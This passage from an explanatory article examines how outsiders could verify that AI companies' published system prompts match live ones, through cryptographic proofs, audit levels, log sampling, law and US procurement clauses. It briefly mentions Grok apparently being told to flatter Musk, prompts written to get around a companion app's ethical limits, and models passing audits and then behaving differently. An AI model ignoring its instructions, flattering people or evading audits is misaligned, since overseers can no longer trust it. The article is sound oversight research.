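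The system is also slow. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and Song ran only partial tests on larger models. The idea is promising, but a company couldn't use it for a popular chatbot yet.

Simpler cryptographic schemes prove much less. *AEX* (2026) has providers sign a receipt for each API reply. The receipt can reveal tampering by a middleman, but the paper states that it doesn't prove that no hidden prompts were used. Song describes signed receipts in general as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

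### Outside audits

A company could instead let an independent auditor see what it won't show the public. Lin and colleagues propose confidential reviews in which auditors would check prompts before deployment. Prompts that met the standard could receive a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report and advice on fixing them.

Under this proposal, someone outside the company would read the unpublished layers. But the company would supply the text, so the certificate, like a published prompt, would not prove that the same text was running in production. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes the equivalent problem for models, in which an insurance company passes an audit with one model and then uses another.

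*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit for AI companies. The audits would cover safety and security in general, with system prompts as one item among many. The dates and costs below are the researchers' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly company statements, plus a few weeks of tests | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
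| 2 | Direct evidence, including checks that the audited systems are the deployed ones | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit would hardly help verify a published prompt, since the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. Level 2 is the first level that covers deployment. One of its methods compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, but this could easily miss a rarely triggered line in the prompt even if it correctly identifies the model. Auditors at this level also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

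To check the live prompt directly, an auditor would need the code that assembles prompts, a dated record of every change, and logs of the finished text the model received. The auditor should choose which conversations to examine and include some from their own accounts, which the company shouldn't be able to identify. They could then check that the logs include those conversations and record them correctly. The company could first remove other users' messages from the logs to protect privacy.

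The July 2025 incident shows how useful logs could be. The extra instructions were live for 16 of the month's 744 hours. If an auditor had examined logs from the X bot at 200 random times that month, the chance of including at least one from those hours would have been

1 − (1 − 16/744)²⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

That compares with about 10% for weekly extraction. The auditor could also have done this weeks later, after xAI had deleted the instructions, if the company had kept the logs unaltered. Tamper-evident logging is meant to rule out alteration, but Brundage and colleagues include it only at level 4. Some companies may not have logs at all. noze reports that Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models for other businesses, has this kind of logging off by default.

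A certificate for a prompt would also go out of date quickly, since companies sometimes change prompts several times in a month. Brundage and colleagues recommend certificates that lapse or come under review when something important changes. For prompts, that would require the company to report every change or the auditor to monitor the servers continuously.

### Would the law deter a false prompt?

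*Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, argues for relying on the law. It accepts that a company could publish one prompt and use another, but argues that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in cookies. In its view, most companies are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. The essay also calls for laws that protect and reward whistleblowers. An employee who knew of a secret prompt could then report it, and the company could face charges of securities fraud.

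If a company published a completely false prompt, several employees would probably know, and any of them could expose it. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that a company would publish one.

It is much weaker for the problems that outsiders have found. When xAI stopped updating its repository, the old files became misleading without anyone writing a false sentence. Anthropic calls its published text the core prompt, so leaving out the memory instructions doesn't make that description false. When old code accidentally added text to Grok's prompt, no whistleblower could have reported it, because apparently nobody knew. Fraud cases generally require a false or misleading statement that the company made knowingly or recklessly, which would be hard to show in these cases.

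Whistleblowers would also be less help with a small, brief change, because the only person who knows about it may be the one who made it. In February 2025, according to xAI, a single employee changed Grok's prompt.

A company could strengthen the legal threat by making a more specific promise. For example, it could say "This is every instruction our app gave this model on 1 December with search and memory off", which would be false if a single line were missing. A vaguer claim, such as "This is our core prompt", is hard to disprove. The company could also mark what it had left out, so that readers would at least know something was missing. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies black out dangerous material, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if they explain why and have outside experts vouch for the hidden part. However, a company that faced liability for every missing line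 might publish nothing.

Lin and colleagues cite a case in which a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for writing system prompts that got around an AI companion app's ethical limits. The ruling concerned what the prompts did, not whether a published version was accurate.

### US government purchasing rules

The US government has begun to ask its AI suppliers about system prompts. The main rules are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) that requires federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Publishing the system prompt might be one way to let users see them, and compliance would then depend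 on the published text being accurate.

But the memo makes it optional for agencies to ask for system prompts. They must ask for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to send feedback, and they may ask for system prompts when they want more information. The memo doesn't include a test for comparing a disclosed prompt with the live one. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

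The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a contract clause. If the government asks, a contractor must provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior, so a summary could be enough. The contractor must also give advance notice of important changes to safety policies and content moderation settings. This requirement doesn't mention prompts, so an unreported prompt change would violate it only if it counted as such a change.

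Still, the clause makes these transparency duties a condition of payment, and the department can withhold money from a contractor that doesn't fix a violation. A contractor that knowingly lied about its prompt to get paid might also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This arrangement is close to what the AI Futures Project wants, but it covers descriptions given to the government, not the prompts that companies publish.

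The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, took a different approach in a draft contract clause it published for comment in June 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the draft listed system prompts as one way that biased content could enter a model, and let the government test a supplier's model at any time without warning. Those tests would examine the model's answers, so they would not depend on the supplier describing its prompt accurately. The draft also exempted trade secrets from some documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and many companies regard their prompts as trade secrets.

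GSA issued a revised clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The revision incorporated some public comments, so it may differ from the draft on these points.

### Auditing answers as well as instructions

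In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue that regulators shouldn't treat system prompts as primary evidence that a model is safe. A regulator that approved a well-written prompt would be certifying what the developer intended, but the model might ignore the prompt. A company could also satisfy the regulator with an acceptable prompt and then change the model's behavior through further training. Neumann and colleagues want auditors to test the model's answers in realistic conditions and repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

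A perfect match between the published and live prompts wouldn't make a chatbot safe, because even flawless attestation would prove only that the model had received the instructions, not that it had followed them.

But they think that records of prompt versions, reasons for changes, deployment settings and approvers' names can show when and why a company changed its instructions, and sometimes expose a gap between its promises and its practice. Those records are useful only if they describe the prompts that were in use.

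Tests of a model's answers can't replace proof from the company, because the same behavior can have several causes. A trustworthy log of the X bot's live prompts would have shown whether xAI had told it to flatter Musk in November 2025.
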